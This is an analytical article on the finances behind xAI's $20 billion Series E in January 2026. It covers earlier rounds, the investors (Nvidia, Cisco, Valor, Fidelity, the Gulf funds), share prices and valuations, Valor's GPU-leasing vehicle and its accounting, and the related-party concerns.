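# Nvidia, Cisco and Gulf Sovereign Funds as Investors in xAI's January 2026 Series E

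## xAI and its backers before the round, 2023 to mid-2025

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023 with eleven researchers. It makes the chatbot Grok. Since March 2025 it has also owned X, the social network formerly known as Twitter, and it runs the Colossus data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee. On 6 January 2026 xAI announced that investors had put $20 billion into it in a single round of funding, the Series E. They included Nvidia, which supplies chips for those data centres, Cisco, which sells networking equipment, and state-owned investment funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI a month later. The AI business has changed its name twice since then, to SpaceXAI in July 2026 and to SpaceXSI in October.

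Several of the Series E investors already owned xAI shares. The American investment firms Valor Equity Partners and Fidelity had bought in by May 2024, and Nvidia and the two Gulf funds by December 2024. In the Series E, they were therefore deciding whether to invest more in a company that had needed large sums of new money every few months.

### Why xAI needed outside money

As a private company xAI did not have to publish accounts. Its finances became public only in 2026, when SpaceX prepared to list its shares and filed an S-1, the registration document that the US securities regulator requires before a listing. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), xAI and X together form the "AI segment", with these results:

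| AI segment, $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Research and development | 0.2 | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| Operating loss | 4.0 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Capital spending | 0.5 | 5.6 | 12.7 |

The 2023 loss is misleading because $3.8 billion of it was a non-cash write-down, mainly of the Twitter brand after the name changed to X. The problem is that revenue barely changed in two years, while capital spending, which goes to lasting assets such as buildings and servers, rose more than twenty-five-fold.

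The two businesses needed roughly $14 billion in 2025, before interest, and about nine-tenths of it went to construction and equipment. This figure is their capital spending plus the $1.2 billion adjusted loss that SpaceX reports for them, which leaves out depreciation (the yearly charge for the declining value of equipment), pay in the form of shares, and restructuring costs. Adding capital spending to the operating loss instead gives $19 billion, but that counts some of the chips twice, because the operating loss already includes depreciation.

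Very little of the revenue came from AI. According to SpaceX, substantially all of it in 2023 and 2024 came from advertising, subscriptions and data licensing on X. In 2025, advertising brought in $1.8 billion of the $3.2 billion, and the rest combines Grok subscriptions with X's own. The accounts combine the two companies for all three years, although xAI did not own X until March 2025. Before that date, xAI itself therefore had almost no income, and investors were paying for nearly everything it did.

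xAI bought graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. Chipmakers first designed them to draw images, and most AI models now train and run on them. xAI installed the first part of Colossus, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, in the shell of an existing factory in Memphis and had it working in 122 days. By the end of 2024 it was preparing to double the number of GPUs. Buying the chips adds to expenses for several years through depreciation. Higher GPU depreciation accounted for $1.7 billion of the $3.9 billion rise in the segment's research costs in 2025.

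### How a private funding round works

A private company raises money in funding rounds by selling newly created shares to a limited group of investors at a negotiated price per share, whereas a listed company can sell new shares to anyone with a brokerage account. The money from a round goes to the company, not to the earlier shareholders, whose percentage of the company shrinks because there are now more shares. Rounds are usually lettered in order, so the Series B follows the Series A.

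The price also implies a value for the whole company. xAI's Series B, in May 2024, shows the arithmetic. Musk put the company's value before the investment at $18 billion, as Fortune (2024) reported, and SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $6B at $24B valuation* (2024) gave the figure after it. The price per share, which became public two years later, was $11.97. At that price:

- $18 billion corresponds to about 1.5 billion existing shares.
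- $6 billion buys about 0.5 billion new ones.
- The resulting 2 billion shares, at $11.97 each, come to $24 billion.

A few new investors paid $6 billion for a quarter of xAI, which gave the company a post-money valuation of $24 billion. That valuation applies their price per share to every other share, including ordinary shares with weaker rights.

The new shares in such rounds are usually preferred stock, which ranks ahead of ordinary shares and can normally be converted into them. The terms of xAI's preferred stock, as SpaceX describes them, were fairly standard. If xAI was bought or closed down, a preferred holder would receive either the original price plus any declared but unpaid dividend, or the amount due after converting to ordinary shares, whichever was larger. In a sale at $5 per ordinary share, for example, a Series B investor would receive the original $11.97 a share, while in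 a sale at $30 the same investor would receive $30. Lenders are paid before all shareholders, however, so a failed company may have too little left to cover its preferred stock.

xAI's preferred shares from Series B onwards carried an annual dividend of about 5% of the purchase price, but only if the board declared it, and the board declared none through the end of 2025. Each of these shares had one vote, compared with ten for a Series A share. Musk held a majority of the votes throughout, so even large investors did not gain control.

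A financial investor, such as a fund manager, wants a return on its shares. A strategic investor wants that too, but also invests for reasons to do with its own business, usually because it is a supplier, customer or partner of the company. Nvidia, which made the chips xAI was buying, is the obvious example here. Some investors are harder to classify. Valor, a private equity firm whose founder Antonio Gracias sits on SpaceX's board, looks like a financial investor in these early rounds, but in late 2025 it also began leasing chips to xAI.

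### Four rounds, from Series A to Series D

xAI's first outside money came in late 2023. Wagner (2023), in *Elon Musk seeks to raise $1 billion for xAI*, reported a regulatory filing in which the company sought $1 billion and had already raised nearly $135 million. That money came from four investors, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk-backed AI startup X.AI files for $1 billion equity offering*; filings of this kind give the number of investors but not their names. Musk replied the next day that xAI was not raising funds "right now". Fox Business' *Elon Musk's AI start-up xAI looks to raise $1 billion, filing shows* reported that the filing also described a binding agreement for the remaining $865 million, so the filing and Musk's statement could both be true.

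According to the S-1, xAI issued one billion Series A shares at $1 each. Outside holders received 750 million of them before the end of 2023, and X held the other 250 million. X's quarter of the shares fits Musk's November 2023 statement that X's investors would own 25% of xAI. People who had financed the purchase of Twitter therefore had an indirect interest in xAI almost from the start.

Many of them then bought shares directly. The Series B investors included Valor, the Dubai-based firm Vy Capital, Saudi Arabia's Kingdom Holding, and the Silicon Valley firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s xAI raises $6bn in bid to challenge OpenAI* (2024) noted that the same investors had backed Musk's $44 billion takeover of Twitter. Loyalty to Musk probably mattered as much as any judgement of Grok, which was six months old. The round put xAI, then little more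 than a year old, in the same funding range as Anthropic, which had raised over $8 billion by then, but well short of OpenAI, which had raised $13 billion from Microsoft and others.

| Round | Date | Amount | Price per share | Post-money valuation | Backers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | December 2023 | $1.0 billion | $1.00 | – | X, with a quarter of the shares |
| Series B | May 2024 | $6 billion announced, $7.0 billion by year end | $11.97 | $24 billion | Valor, Fidelity, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Vy Capital, Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, Kingdom Holding |
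| Series C | December 2024 | $6.0 billion | $21.65 | about $50 billion | Nvidia, AMD, Qatar Investment Authority, MGX, Valor, Fidelity, BlackRock and others |
| Series D | mid-2025 | $6.4 billion | $36.56 | above $120 billion | SpaceX, with about $2.0 billion |

Two of the amounts differ from the announcements. xAI announced $6 billion for the Series B, but SpaceX counts 584.9 million shares at $11.97, or $7.0 billion, all issued during 2024. The most likely explanation is that xAI kept selling shares at that price after May. The mid-2025 equity raise, first announced as $5 billion, corresponds to a Series D that had reached 175 million shares and $6.4 billion by the end of the year. SpaceX held nearly a third of those shares.

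### When the later backers first bought

Fidelity and Valor were listed as investors in xAI's May 2024 round, and both invested again in the Series C that December. The Series C was the first round in which xAI named Nvidia, the Qatar Investment Authority and the Abu Dhabi state investment company MGX as investors.

In its announcement of 23 December, xAI (2024) listed twelve "key investors", among them Fidelity, MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) and Valor, and added separately that "strategic investors NVIDIA and AMD also participated". AMD is Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, so xAI had taken money from the two companies best placed to sell it chips. The list did not include Cisco, or StepStone and Baron Capital, two American investment firms that xAI named as investors in January 2026.

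Any of the three could have taken a small stake earlier, because the published investor lists for both rounds were incomplete. xAI ended its own list with "amongst others", and SiliconANGLE mentioned further Series B participants without naming them. xAI also wrote in the announcement that Nvidia and AMD "continue to support xAI in rapidly scaling our infrastructure", but this more likely refers to supplying equipment, which Nvidia had been doing on a large scale for months, than to an earlier investment. December 2024 is the sound date for all three, though it is only when they were first publicly named as investors. xAI gave no amounts for individual investors, so the size of these first stakes cannot be worked out from the $6 billion total.

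The same announcement shows that Nvidia was a major supplier to xAI as well as an investor. xAI listed Colossus, which it had built to an Nvidia reference design, first among its achievements, and said that Nvidia's Spectrum-X networking equipment would connect the next 100,000 GPUs. It also listed infrastructure first among the uses of the new money. Some of Nvidia's investment was therefore likely to return to it as payment for hardware, although Nvidia was one of at least fourteen investors and the others' money would buy the same hardware.

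### The position in mid-2025

In March 2025 xAI bought X in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, after deducting about $12 billion of X's debt. Holders of xAI preferred stock received the same number of shares of the same series in a new parent company. They now also owned part of a social network that earned most of its revenue from advertising, and their percentage stakes shrank. An investor with 2% of xAI before the merger had about 1.4% of the combined company.

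xAI's earlier investors had large gains on paper. The Series D price of $36.56 was 69% above what Nvidia, MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority had paid about six months earlier, and three times what Valor and Fidelity had paid in the Series B. But there was no public market in which to sell at that price. A large part of the Series D also went to SpaceX, another company under Musk's control, so the price was weaker evidence of xAI's value than one agreed by outsiders alone.

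xAI also borrowed $5 billion in June 2025, and the terms suggest how lenders saw it. SpaceX lists $3 billion of notes and a $1 billion loan at a fixed 12.5%, plus another $1 billion at a floating rate of similar size, all due in 2030. Interest on the whole comes to about $600 million a year, close to a fifth of the AI segment's revenue for 2025. Preferred stock, with its optional dividend, put no such demand on the company's cash. From xAI's side that was a strong reason to go back to its shareholders.

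xAI would soon have to raise more money. The new debt and the Series D together brought in a little over $11 billion, which would last about ten months at the average rate of spending in 2025. In the first quarter of that year, the segment had already spent $2.6 billion on data centres and equipment, against revenue of $0.7 billion. Nvidia, Valor, Fidelity and the two Gulf funds could invest more to keep their percentage stakes, or invest nothing further and be diluted by later investors. Nvidia also had to consider that xAI could not buy more GPUs unless somebody provided the money.

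## July to December 2025: borrowing and leasing to pay for the chips

In the second half of 2025, xAI prepared to sell more preferred stock, in the sale that became the Series E, while also arranging for a separate company to buy Nvidia GPUs and lease them to xAI. Reporters sometimes treated the two deals as a single fundraising. Each had a headline figure of about $20 billion, and the same names appeared in both.

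### Reports and denials, July to November

Lenders had offered xAI more than the $5 billion it borrowed in June, according to a Morgan Stanley statement reported by Verdict. The 12.5% interest rate probably helped attract them. On 12 July, the Wall Street Journal reported SpaceX's $2 billion share of the new equity, according to Malay Mail's *SpaceX pumps US$2b into Elon Musk’s xAI* (2025). Musk also wanted Tesla, his car company, to contribute and planned to let its shareholders vote on it, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Turns to Tesla and SpaceX to Fuel His AI Ambitions* (2025).

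xAI was already looking for more. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Seeks Up to $200 Billion Valuation in New Funding* (2025), published on 11 July, described talks about another $10 billion. Musk answered the same day that xAI was "not seeking funding right now" and had "plenty of capital". Later that month the first reports of a leasing plan appeared. Outlook Business' *xAI in Talks with Valor Equity for $12 B* described talks with Valor about $12 billion for Nvidia chips. In September the television channel CNBC reported a $10 billion raise, and Musk called that "fake news", as Wealth Professional's *Musk denies xAI's $10 billion fundraising claim* recorded.

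By 7 October the leasing plan had grown to $20 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to finance Musk’s xAI chips as part of $20b deal* (2025). About $7.5 billion would be equity, including up to $2 billion from Nvidia, and up to $12.5 billion would be debt. A special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company set up for one transaction, would use the money to buy Nvidia processors and rent them to xAI for five years. The processors would go into Colossus 2, xAI's second large data centre in Memphis. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Nvidia declined to comment and xAI did not respond. Apollo, the investment firm that led the lending, later confirmed the main features.

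In November, CNBC reported that xAI was raising $15 billion in new equity, a Series E, at a $200 billion valuation. The amount was $5 billion more than in the earlier report. Musk replied "false" on 13 November, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk says report on xAI's $15 billion fundraise is 'false'* (2025). The following Tuesday, the Wall Street Journal reported that xAI was in advanced talks to raise $15 billion at a $230 billion valuation. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's wealth, had given investors the terms that evening. Musk's reply therefore came before the $230 billion figure and concerned the CNBC report, as McNamee made clear at the news site Capital Brief. Reuters received the response "Legacy Media Lies" from xAI's press address, apparently an automatic reply.

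The Journal could not tell whether the $230 billion valuation included the new money. Later in November, CNBC (2025) reported that it did not, and that xAI expected to close the round on 19 December. The $15 billion investment would then bring the valuation to $245 billion and buy 6.1% of the company, compared with 6.5% if the $230 billion had included the new money.

Musk did not say which part of the CNBC report was false. He may have meant the valuation, which was $30 billion below the figure that Birchall gave investors days later. If he meant that xAI was not raising money at all, he was wrong, because xAI had issued 179.2 million Series E shares by 31 December. The denials of July and September are harder to fault. Both included the words "right now", as Musk's 2023 denial of the first funding round had, and a company can negotiate for months without having raised anything.

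### How the chip vehicle works

Valor set up Valor Compute Infrastructure (VCI), a fund that buys chips and leases them out. Apollo's *GPU Lease Financing to Support xAI’s Second Data Center* (2026), which announced the first deal, names Nvidia as an "anchor Limited Partner" in the fund, alongside many of Valor's institutional investors. A limited partner invests in a fund without managing it and can lose no more than it invested. An anchor investor commits early, usually with a large sum, which helps attract others. Apollo did not say how much Nvidia had invested, so the $2 billion in the October report remains an upper limit from unnamed sources.

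The fund does not hold the chips directly. For one of the deals, Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2* describes a new SPV underneath the fund, and the money moves through it like this:

1. VCI puts $1.9 billion of equity into the SPV.
2. Lenders led by Apollo lend the SPV another $3.5 billion, with first claim on its assets.
3. The SPV spends the $5.4 billion on GPUs, which it buys directly from the manufacturer.
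4. It leases them for five years to CTC, an xAI subsidiary, on a "triple net" basis. This normally means that the tenant pays for insurance, maintenance and taxes on top of the rent.
5. The SPV uses the rent to pay interest and repay the lenders. VCI's investors receive what is left, in quarterly payments.
6. After five years the SPV still owns the chips and can sell them or lease them again.

xAI may also buy the chips at the end of the lease, according to Wallstreetcn's *Musk's "Financial Skills"* (2025), a summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information. The attraction for xAI is that it gets the use of $5.4 billion of hardware without finding $5.4 billion first. The chipmaker receives its money when the SPV buys the chips, and the SPV's investors and lenders wait for theirs.

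#### If the chips lose value

GPUs lose value quickly because each new generation does more work for the same electricity. Most of that loss falls on xAI as long as it pays its rent. CTC pays $6.6 billion over five years for equipment that cost $5.4 billion, so the vehicle gets back more than the purchase price even if the chips are worthless by then. xAI has to keep paying the agreed rent even if the chips fall far behind what its competitors use.

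VCI's investors are exposed only to the equipment's resale value. Valor's presentation to them projected returns for two resale outcomes, according to Wallstreetcn's *PE giant Apollo provides $3 billion in financing to purchase NVIDIA chips* (2026), another summary of The Information's reporting. In the "base case", the vehicle sells the equipment after five years for a quarter of what it paid, and investors earn more than 22% a year. In the adverse case, a recycler buys the equipment for its gold and copper, and investors earn nearly 17% a year. These are a fund manager's sales projections, and both assume that the rent is paid.

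#### If xAI stops paying

The vehicle would first seek payment from whoever guarantees the lease. If that failed, it could take back the chips and sell them or lease them to someone else. If this happened at the start, with the full $3.5 billion still owed on $5.4 billion of chips, the equity investors would absorb the first $1.9 billion of any loss. The lenders would be repaid in full as long as the chips fetched at least 65% of their cost.

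Later in the lease, the lenders' safety depends on whether the vehicle repays the loan faster than the chips lose value. In July, lenders wanted repayment within three years for this reason, according to the news aggregator CryptoRank, but Apollo's notes in the deal described above run for five. Instead of the shorter term, lenders got a large cushion of equity, about 35% of the purchase price. Wallstreetcn compared the planned share, close to 40%, with 10% to 20% in other recent data centre deals. Meta was raising $3 billion of equity and $26 billion of debt for its data centre in Louisiana, but that deal covered the whole data centre, and buildings keep their value longer than chips.

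Taking the chips back would also be difficult, because they sit in xAI's own buildings, moving them is expensive, and it is unclear who else would want to use them there. Valor is also a shareholder in xAI, so it would have to decide whether to remove equipment that its own investment depends on. xAI is most likely to default when demand for AI has fallen, which is also when used GPUs would sell for the least. Apollo called the deal "downside-protected", which describes the lenders' position much better than that of VCI's investors.

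The xAI company X.AI Corp. guaranteed some of CTC's obligations under the first lease, so Bloomberg was only partly right in October when it described the structure as backed by the GPUs rather than by the company. The second lease has a guarantee from SpaceX, so lenders can rely on a much larger company as well as the chips.

### Three leases, $20 billion of rent

SpaceX disclosed three leases between CTC and Valor in its S-1:

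| Lease | Date | Amount financed | Total payments | Payments above the amount financed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | October 2025, amended 10 November | about $5,330 million (estimate) | $6,986 million | about $1,660 million |
| Second | January 2026, amended 18 February | $5,365 million | $6,633 million | $1,268 million |
| Third | 24 April 2026 | not disclosed | $6,587 million | – |

The estimate for the first lease is the $4,507 million that CTC still owed at the end of 2025, plus the year's payments, minus the year's interest. It is within about 1% of the $5.4 billion figure that Apollo gave for the hardware.

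Apollo made two loans, each of $3.5 billion towards a $5.4 billion purchase. It announced one on 7 January 2026, the day after xAI announced its Series E. This is almost certainly the loan behind the first lease, since The Information dated Apollo's first loan to November. The other loan dates from February 2026, and its notes fall due on 18 February 2031, exactly five years after CTC and Valor amended the second lease.

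The three leases total $20.2 billion. CTC paid $885 million in 2025 and $1,917 million from January to April 2026, leaving $17.4 billion. Spread over five years, the leases come to about $4 billion a year. That is more than the AI segment's 2025 revenue, so xAI needs either rapid growth or continued outside money just to pay for these chips.

#### What the borrowing costs

SpaceX gives neither an interest rate nor a payment schedule for the leases, so the cost can only be an estimate. The second lease is the easiest to work out because the amount financed, the total payments and the five-year term are all known. If CTC paid in 60 equal monthly instalments, each would be about $110.6 million. The monthly interest rate r then has to satisfy

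5,365 = 110.6 × [1 − (1 + r)^−60] / r

which gives r of about 0.72%, or 8.7% a year.

The true rate is probably higher, because CTC seems to pay a large sum at the start of each lease. Equal instalments on the first lease would have been $116 million a month, or roughly $230 million by the end of 2025, but CTC paid $885 million. Paying early raises the rate because CTC has the use of less money for the same total charge. If the second lease began with a payment of $700 million and the rest was paid evenly, the rate would be about 10%.

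The first lease was more expensive. At the end of 2025 CTC owed $4,507 million on it, and the remaining payments, including interest, came to $6,101 million. If the payments are spread evenly over the rest of a five-year term, the implied interest rate is about 13% a year. If more of the rent falls in the later years, the rate is somewhat lower. Either rate is close to the 12.5% that xAI was paying on the notes it had sold in June. Leasing let xAI borrow more, but at first it did not make borrowing much cheaper.

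SpaceX's purchase of xAI on 2 February 2026 probably explains most of the fall in cost. Apollo had agreed to the second loan before Musk decided on the merger, and The Information's sources expected an interest rate of 9.5%. The final rate on the notes was 7.375%, a difference of about $74 million a year on $3.5 billion. Apollo says the SpaceX guarantee helped support the notes' investment-grade profile, meaning a low expected risk of default. xAI appears to have received at least some of the benefit, since the second lease costs it roughly $400 million less than the first for about the same amount of financing.

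### Why the leases count as loans

In a sale and leaseback, a company sells equipment for cash and rents it back from the buyer. If the deal counts as a sale for accounting purposes, the equipment leaves the seller's balance sheet and the cash does not count as borrowing. Under US accounting rules, it counts as a sale only if the buyer gains control of the equipment and the leaseback is not a "finance lease", which leaves the seller with most of the equipment's economic value. A lease can be a finance lease because it lasts for most of the equipment's useful life, because the rent covers nearly all of the equipment's value, or because the seller is reasonably certain to buy the equipment back at the end.

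A deal that does not pass the accounting test for a sale is called a failed sale-leaseback, though the buyer still pays for the chips and the seller still owes rent. SpaceX says the Valor deals failed because the leases would have been finance leases. It does not specify which finance-lease test they met, but the rent alone exceeds the purchase price by about a quarter, and the reported option to buy the chips also suggests a finance lease.

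xAI therefore keeps the chips on its books and depreciates them as if it owned them. Valor's money appears as debt, and each rent payment divides into interest and repayment. The debt stood at $4.5 billion at the end of 2025. After the second lease it was $9.0 billion at the end of March 2026, or 31% of everything SpaceX owed to lenders.

xAI has its own debt to Valor, which covers the whole purchase price and not just the part that Apollo lent. Its reported debt is therefore higher than if it had borrowed $3.5 billion from Apollo directly and raised the rest from shareholders. Quartz had reported in October that the vehicle, not xAI, would retain the debt, but that is legally true only of the Apollo loan.

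SpaceX says in its accounts only that the deals were "deemed" failed sale-leasebacks. Roytburg (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion* that SpaceX's auditor, PwC, had refused to treat them as ordinary leases. That is possible, but the word "deemed" is not evidence of a dispute, because companies normally apply these accounting rules themselves before an auditor checks the result.

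The sale-leaseback label is also slightly odd, because in Apollo's description the SPV buys the chips from the manufacturer, not from xAI. Sale-leaseback rules can apply when the future lessee already controls the equipment before the lease begins, and in the first deal CTC may already have had the chips. Wallstreetcn reported that about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running at Colossus 2 by mid-October. The deal closed in November, and Apollo's announcement names GB200s. If these were the same chips, part of the first $5.4 billion reimbursed xAI for hardware it had already bought, rather than paying Nvidia for new orders.

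### Antonio Gracias on both sides

Antonio Gracias, who runs Valor, sits on SpaceX's board. Since buying xAI, SpaceX has owed his firm billions of dollars in rent. Gracias is also an old friend of Musk and has sat on the boards of several of Musk's companies.

Valor and Gracias also own about 4% of SpaceX, according to Bloomberg's *Gracias’ Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026), but this gives them only a weak reason not to want SpaceX to overpay. If the rent were $100 million too high, they would bear about $4 million of the cost through their SpaceX shares, while the vehicle Valor manages would receive the full $100 million.

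In Roytburg's article, two specialists criticised the leases. Nell Minow, who chairs the governance advisory firm ValueEdge Advisors, called them "deeply troubling" and said they were among the worst related-party deals she had seen. Companies usually state that their deals with insiders are at arm's length, meaning on terms no worse than a stranger would offer. SpaceX gives this assurance about its dealings with Tesla but not about the Valor leases. Robert Willens, an accounting and tax expert at Columbia Business School, argued that without it, high rents could be a "disguised dividend" to an insider.

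The missing sentence is weaker evidence than it looks, because SpaceX gives the assurance only for its own agreements with Tesla. It gives none for xAI's purchases from Tesla, which came to $506 million in 2025, or for the office that X leases from another Musk company. More likely, SpaceX would not vouch for contracts that xAI and X had negotiated before it owned them. That explanation does not work for the third lease, which CTC signed almost three months after the merger.

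Roytburg also reported that SpaceX had not disclosed whether Gracias stayed out of the board's decisions on the leases. SpaceX did not own xAI in October 2025, so SpaceX's board had no obvious part in approving the first lease. CTC first signed the second lease in January, just before the merger, and amended it afterwards. At the time of the April lease, Gracias was both a director of the tenant's parent company and the head of the landlord, so his role in that decision is the most important one to know.

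Apart from how the board approved the terms, there is some doubt about whether they were fair. Apollo, an outside lender, supplied about two-thirds of the money for the second deal at 7.375%, which looks like a market rate. The doubt concerns the other third, on which Valor told investors to expect at least 17% a year. In late 2025 xAI was borrowing at 12.5% and may have had no cheaper way to raise such sums. By April 2026 it belonged to SpaceX, which had just borrowed $20 billion without collateral at an effective 4.58%. That was a short-term loan with a floating rate, so it is not directly comparable to a five-year lease, but it suggests that SpaceX could have bought the third set of chips more cheaply by borrowing the money itself.

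Neither SpaceX nor Valor responded to Roytburg's request for comment. World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* also reports no immediate response from Valor. SpaceX did promise to adopt a policy on deals with insiders when it listed, but all three leases came before that policy. Under it, the audit committee reviews such deals, and any member with an interest in a deal stays out of the discussion and the vote.

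### Was the October package the Series E?

The October package and the Series E were almost certainly separate. Investors in Valor's vehicle own part of a fund whose SPVs own chips, while Series E investors bought preferred stock in xAI. When SpaceX bought xAI, the Series E shares became SpaceX shares, and the money from Valor's vehicle stayed on the books as debt.

The dates also rule out the possibility that the $20 billion xAI raised in its Series E was the same money as the $20 billion planned for Valor's vehicle. When xAI announced the Series E on 6 January 2026, only the first hardware purchase had closed, for $5.4 billion. If the third purchase was about as large as the other two, the vehicle had financed roughly $16 billion of chips by the end of April, still less than planned. Wallstreetcn's summary also describes the January funding as a separate round.

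The confusion began with the October report, in which Bloomberg presented the vehicle's $20 billion as an enlargement of xAI's "ongoing funding round". xAI may well have been discussing the vehicle and the round with the same people then, and Valor and Nvidia later invested in both. How Nvidia divided its money between the two remains uncertain. The reported $2 billion was for the vehicle and is not the size of Nvidia's Series E investment.

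Selling shares and leasing chips are connected in practice, because cash from the shares can pay the rent. At the end of December 2025, CTC still had $6.1 billion to pay on its first lease, and a second was about to begin. If xAI had failed, Valor's vehicle could have reclaimed its chips and claimed unpaid rent as a creditor, and the Series E investors would have ranked behind it.

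## January 2026: who invested and on what terms

On 6 January 2026, xAI announced that it had completed its Series E, raising $20 billion against a target of $15 billion. xAI (2026) named eight investors. Six were Valor Equity Partners, StepStone Group, Fidelity Management & Research Company, Baron Capital Group, the Qatar Investment Authority and Abu Dhabi's MGX. It described the other two, Nvidia and Cisco's investment arm, as strategic investors who "continue to support xAI in rapidly scaling our compute infrastructure".

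xAI had used almost the same words about Nvidia and AMD in December 2024. AMD is missing from the January list, but it may have invested again, because xAI also mentioned "other key partners" without naming them.

xAI said it would spend the money on infrastructure, on new AI products and on research, and gave no amounts for any of these. It put infrastructure first, as it had a year earlier. By its own count it had ended 2025 with more than one million "H100 GPU equivalents" at its two Colossus sites. The H100 is an Nvidia GPU from the Hopper generation, and the measure converts newer chips into the number of H100s that would do the same work. The actual number of chips is therefore smaller. xAI also claimed about 600 million monthly users for X and the Grok apps combined. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI closes 20 billion dollar funding round* pointed out that far fewer people probably use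 Grok itself.

xAI did not give a valuation, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) noted that it also left out the individual investments and the split between debt and equity. The article repeated that Nvidia had planned to invest as much as $2 billion, but that figure came from the October report about the chip-leasing vehicle.

### All of it was equity

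SpaceX later disclosed that, by 31 December 2025, xAI had authorised 265.0 million Series E shares at $75.46 each, which comes to $19.997 billion. xAI therefore raised the $20 billion entirely by selling preferred stock, with no debt.

The money arrived in stages:

| Series E purchases | Shares | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by 31 December 2025 | 179.2 million | $13.5 billion |
| Issued from 1 January to 2 February 2026 | about 78 million | $5.9 billion |
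| Tesla, agreed on 16 January and paid on 12 March | 26.5 million | $2.0 billion |
| Total | about 284 million | $21.4 billion |

At the end of December, xAI had not reached its original $15 billion target. Close to a third of the $20 billion came in the new year, either in the first few days or after xAI had called the round complete. Tesla's purchase took the total above $20 billion and the number of shares above the 265 million that xAI had authorised in December, which suggests xAI was not counting on Tesla when it set the size of the round.

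SpaceX had bought nearly a third of the Series D. It held none of the Series E shares that xAI had issued by the end of December, so outsiders had more influence on the price this time.

### A price of $75.46

The Series E price was more than twice the $36.56 of the Series D, about six months earlier, and more than six times what Valor and Fidelity had paid in the Series B. Press reports put the valuation at about $230 billion, but they left some doubt about whether this included the new money. The number of xAI shares that SpaceX acquired in February 2026 settles the matter:

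- SpaceX issued 443.4 million of its own shares, at 0.1433 for each xAI share. That accounts for about 3.09 billion xAI shares.
- It also paid $2.9 billion in cash at $75.46 a share, which covers about 39 million more.
- At the Series E price, these 3.13 billion shares come to $236 billion.

This total leaves out the xAI shares that SpaceX already owned and the options that employees had not yet exercised, so the full figure is higher. The $230 billion must therefore be the value before the investment, as CNBC had reported in November. After the investment, xAI was valued at about $250 billion, or 78 times the AI segment's 2025 revenue. The $20 billion bought 8% of the company.

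Musk had a personal interest in a high price, which is some reason to treat the price with caution. In November 2025, the month in which investors received the terms, xAI granted him a share award in twelve parts. He would earn the first part if xAI reached a valuation of $213 billion and raised at least $2 billion from investors at the time. Each part was worth 1% of the valuation, so the first came to about $2.1 billion. The Series E almost certainly triggered this first part, which Musk had earned by March 2026, when SpaceX replaced the award with another.

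The buyers would normally want a low price, but Valor, Fidelity, Nvidia and the two Gulf funds already owned xAI shares, whose reported value rose with the price of the new ones. An investor with a large existing holding and a small new purchase could therefore gain on paper from paying more. StepStone, Baron and Cisco, which xAI had not previously named as investors, probably had less to gain this way.

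In 2025, an existing shareholder sold 11.8 million ordinary xAI shares back to Musk's companies for $600 million, or about $51 each, a third less than the Series E price. Ordinary shares have weaker rights, however, and the sale may have taken place months before the round, when xAI was worth less.

### What the preferred stock protected against

The Series E carried the same kind of rights as the earlier series, with an optional dividend of $3.77 a share each year. The right to be repaid before ordinary shareholders was worth most to the new investors, because they had paid the highest price. If a buyer had offered $37.73 a share, half the Series E price, Series E holders would have claimed their original $75.46 a share, while Series B holders would have converted to ordinary shares and still tripled their money.

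In a sale, lenders would still be repaid before shareholders. At the end of 2025, xAI and X owed about $22 billion, including the first Valor lease. After the Series E was complete, preferred shareholders of all series could claim about $40 billion. A sale for more than about $62 billion would therefore have repaid both groups in full, leaving aside suppliers and other creditors. xAI could have lost three-quarters of its value before Series E investors lost money in a sale.

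This protection did not cover a stock market listing, when preferred shares would convert into ordinary ones and their holders would bear any fall in the price like other shareholders. The investors had the protection for only a few weeks, because SpaceX exchanged all xAI shares for its own in February.

### Valor

Valor was the financial backer with the closest ties to Musk. Its founder, Antonio Gracias, had backed SpaceX for more than a decade, according to Bloomberg. In May 2026, Bloomberg ranked his SpaceX stake as the largest disclosed after Musk's.

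xAI did not publish the size of Valor's purchase, but SpaceX's list of its large shareholders makes it possible to work out a minimum. SpaceX names thirty Valor entities and gives the exact number of shares that each held in May 2026. Each Series E share had become 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, and SpaceX then split every share into five, so one Series E share corresponds to 0.7165 SpaceX shares. Two of the entities give striking results:

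| Valor entity | SpaceX shares, May 2026 | Equivalent in Series E shares | Cost at $75.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VG 2.0 L.P. | 4,272,795 | 5,963,426 | $450.0 million |
| CV Consortio N LLC | 4,652,600 | 6,493,510 | $490.0 million |

Both amounts are within $300 of a round number, which can hardly be chance. The method also works for an earlier round, since VSV II XAI Holdings held shares that correspond to exactly $20.0 million at the Series B price. The two entities in the table probably bought their shares in the Series E. They could have bought SpaceX shares from other holders after the merger, at the price the merger implied, and the arithmetic would be the same, but this is much less likely.

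Valor's funds therefore probably invested at least $940 million, a little under 5% of the announced $20 billion. They may have invested more, because several other Valor entities hold numbers of shares that do not match a single purchase. Much of this money belongs to Valor's clients, and Gracias claims ownership only to the extent of his financial interest in the funds.

### StepStone, Fidelity and Baron

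StepStone invests in private companies and private funds on behalf of pension funds and other institutions. People saving for a pension may therefore hold an indirect stake in xAI without having chosen it, but xAI gave no figure that would show the size of that stake.

Fidelity and Baron run mutual funds, which pool money from the public. People can put money in or take it out on any business day, so the manager has to value everything the fund owns each day. For a private company without a market price, the manager estimates the value, and the fund reports that estimate when it publishes its holdings. These reports are often the only regular public evidence of what a private company's shareholders think it is worth.

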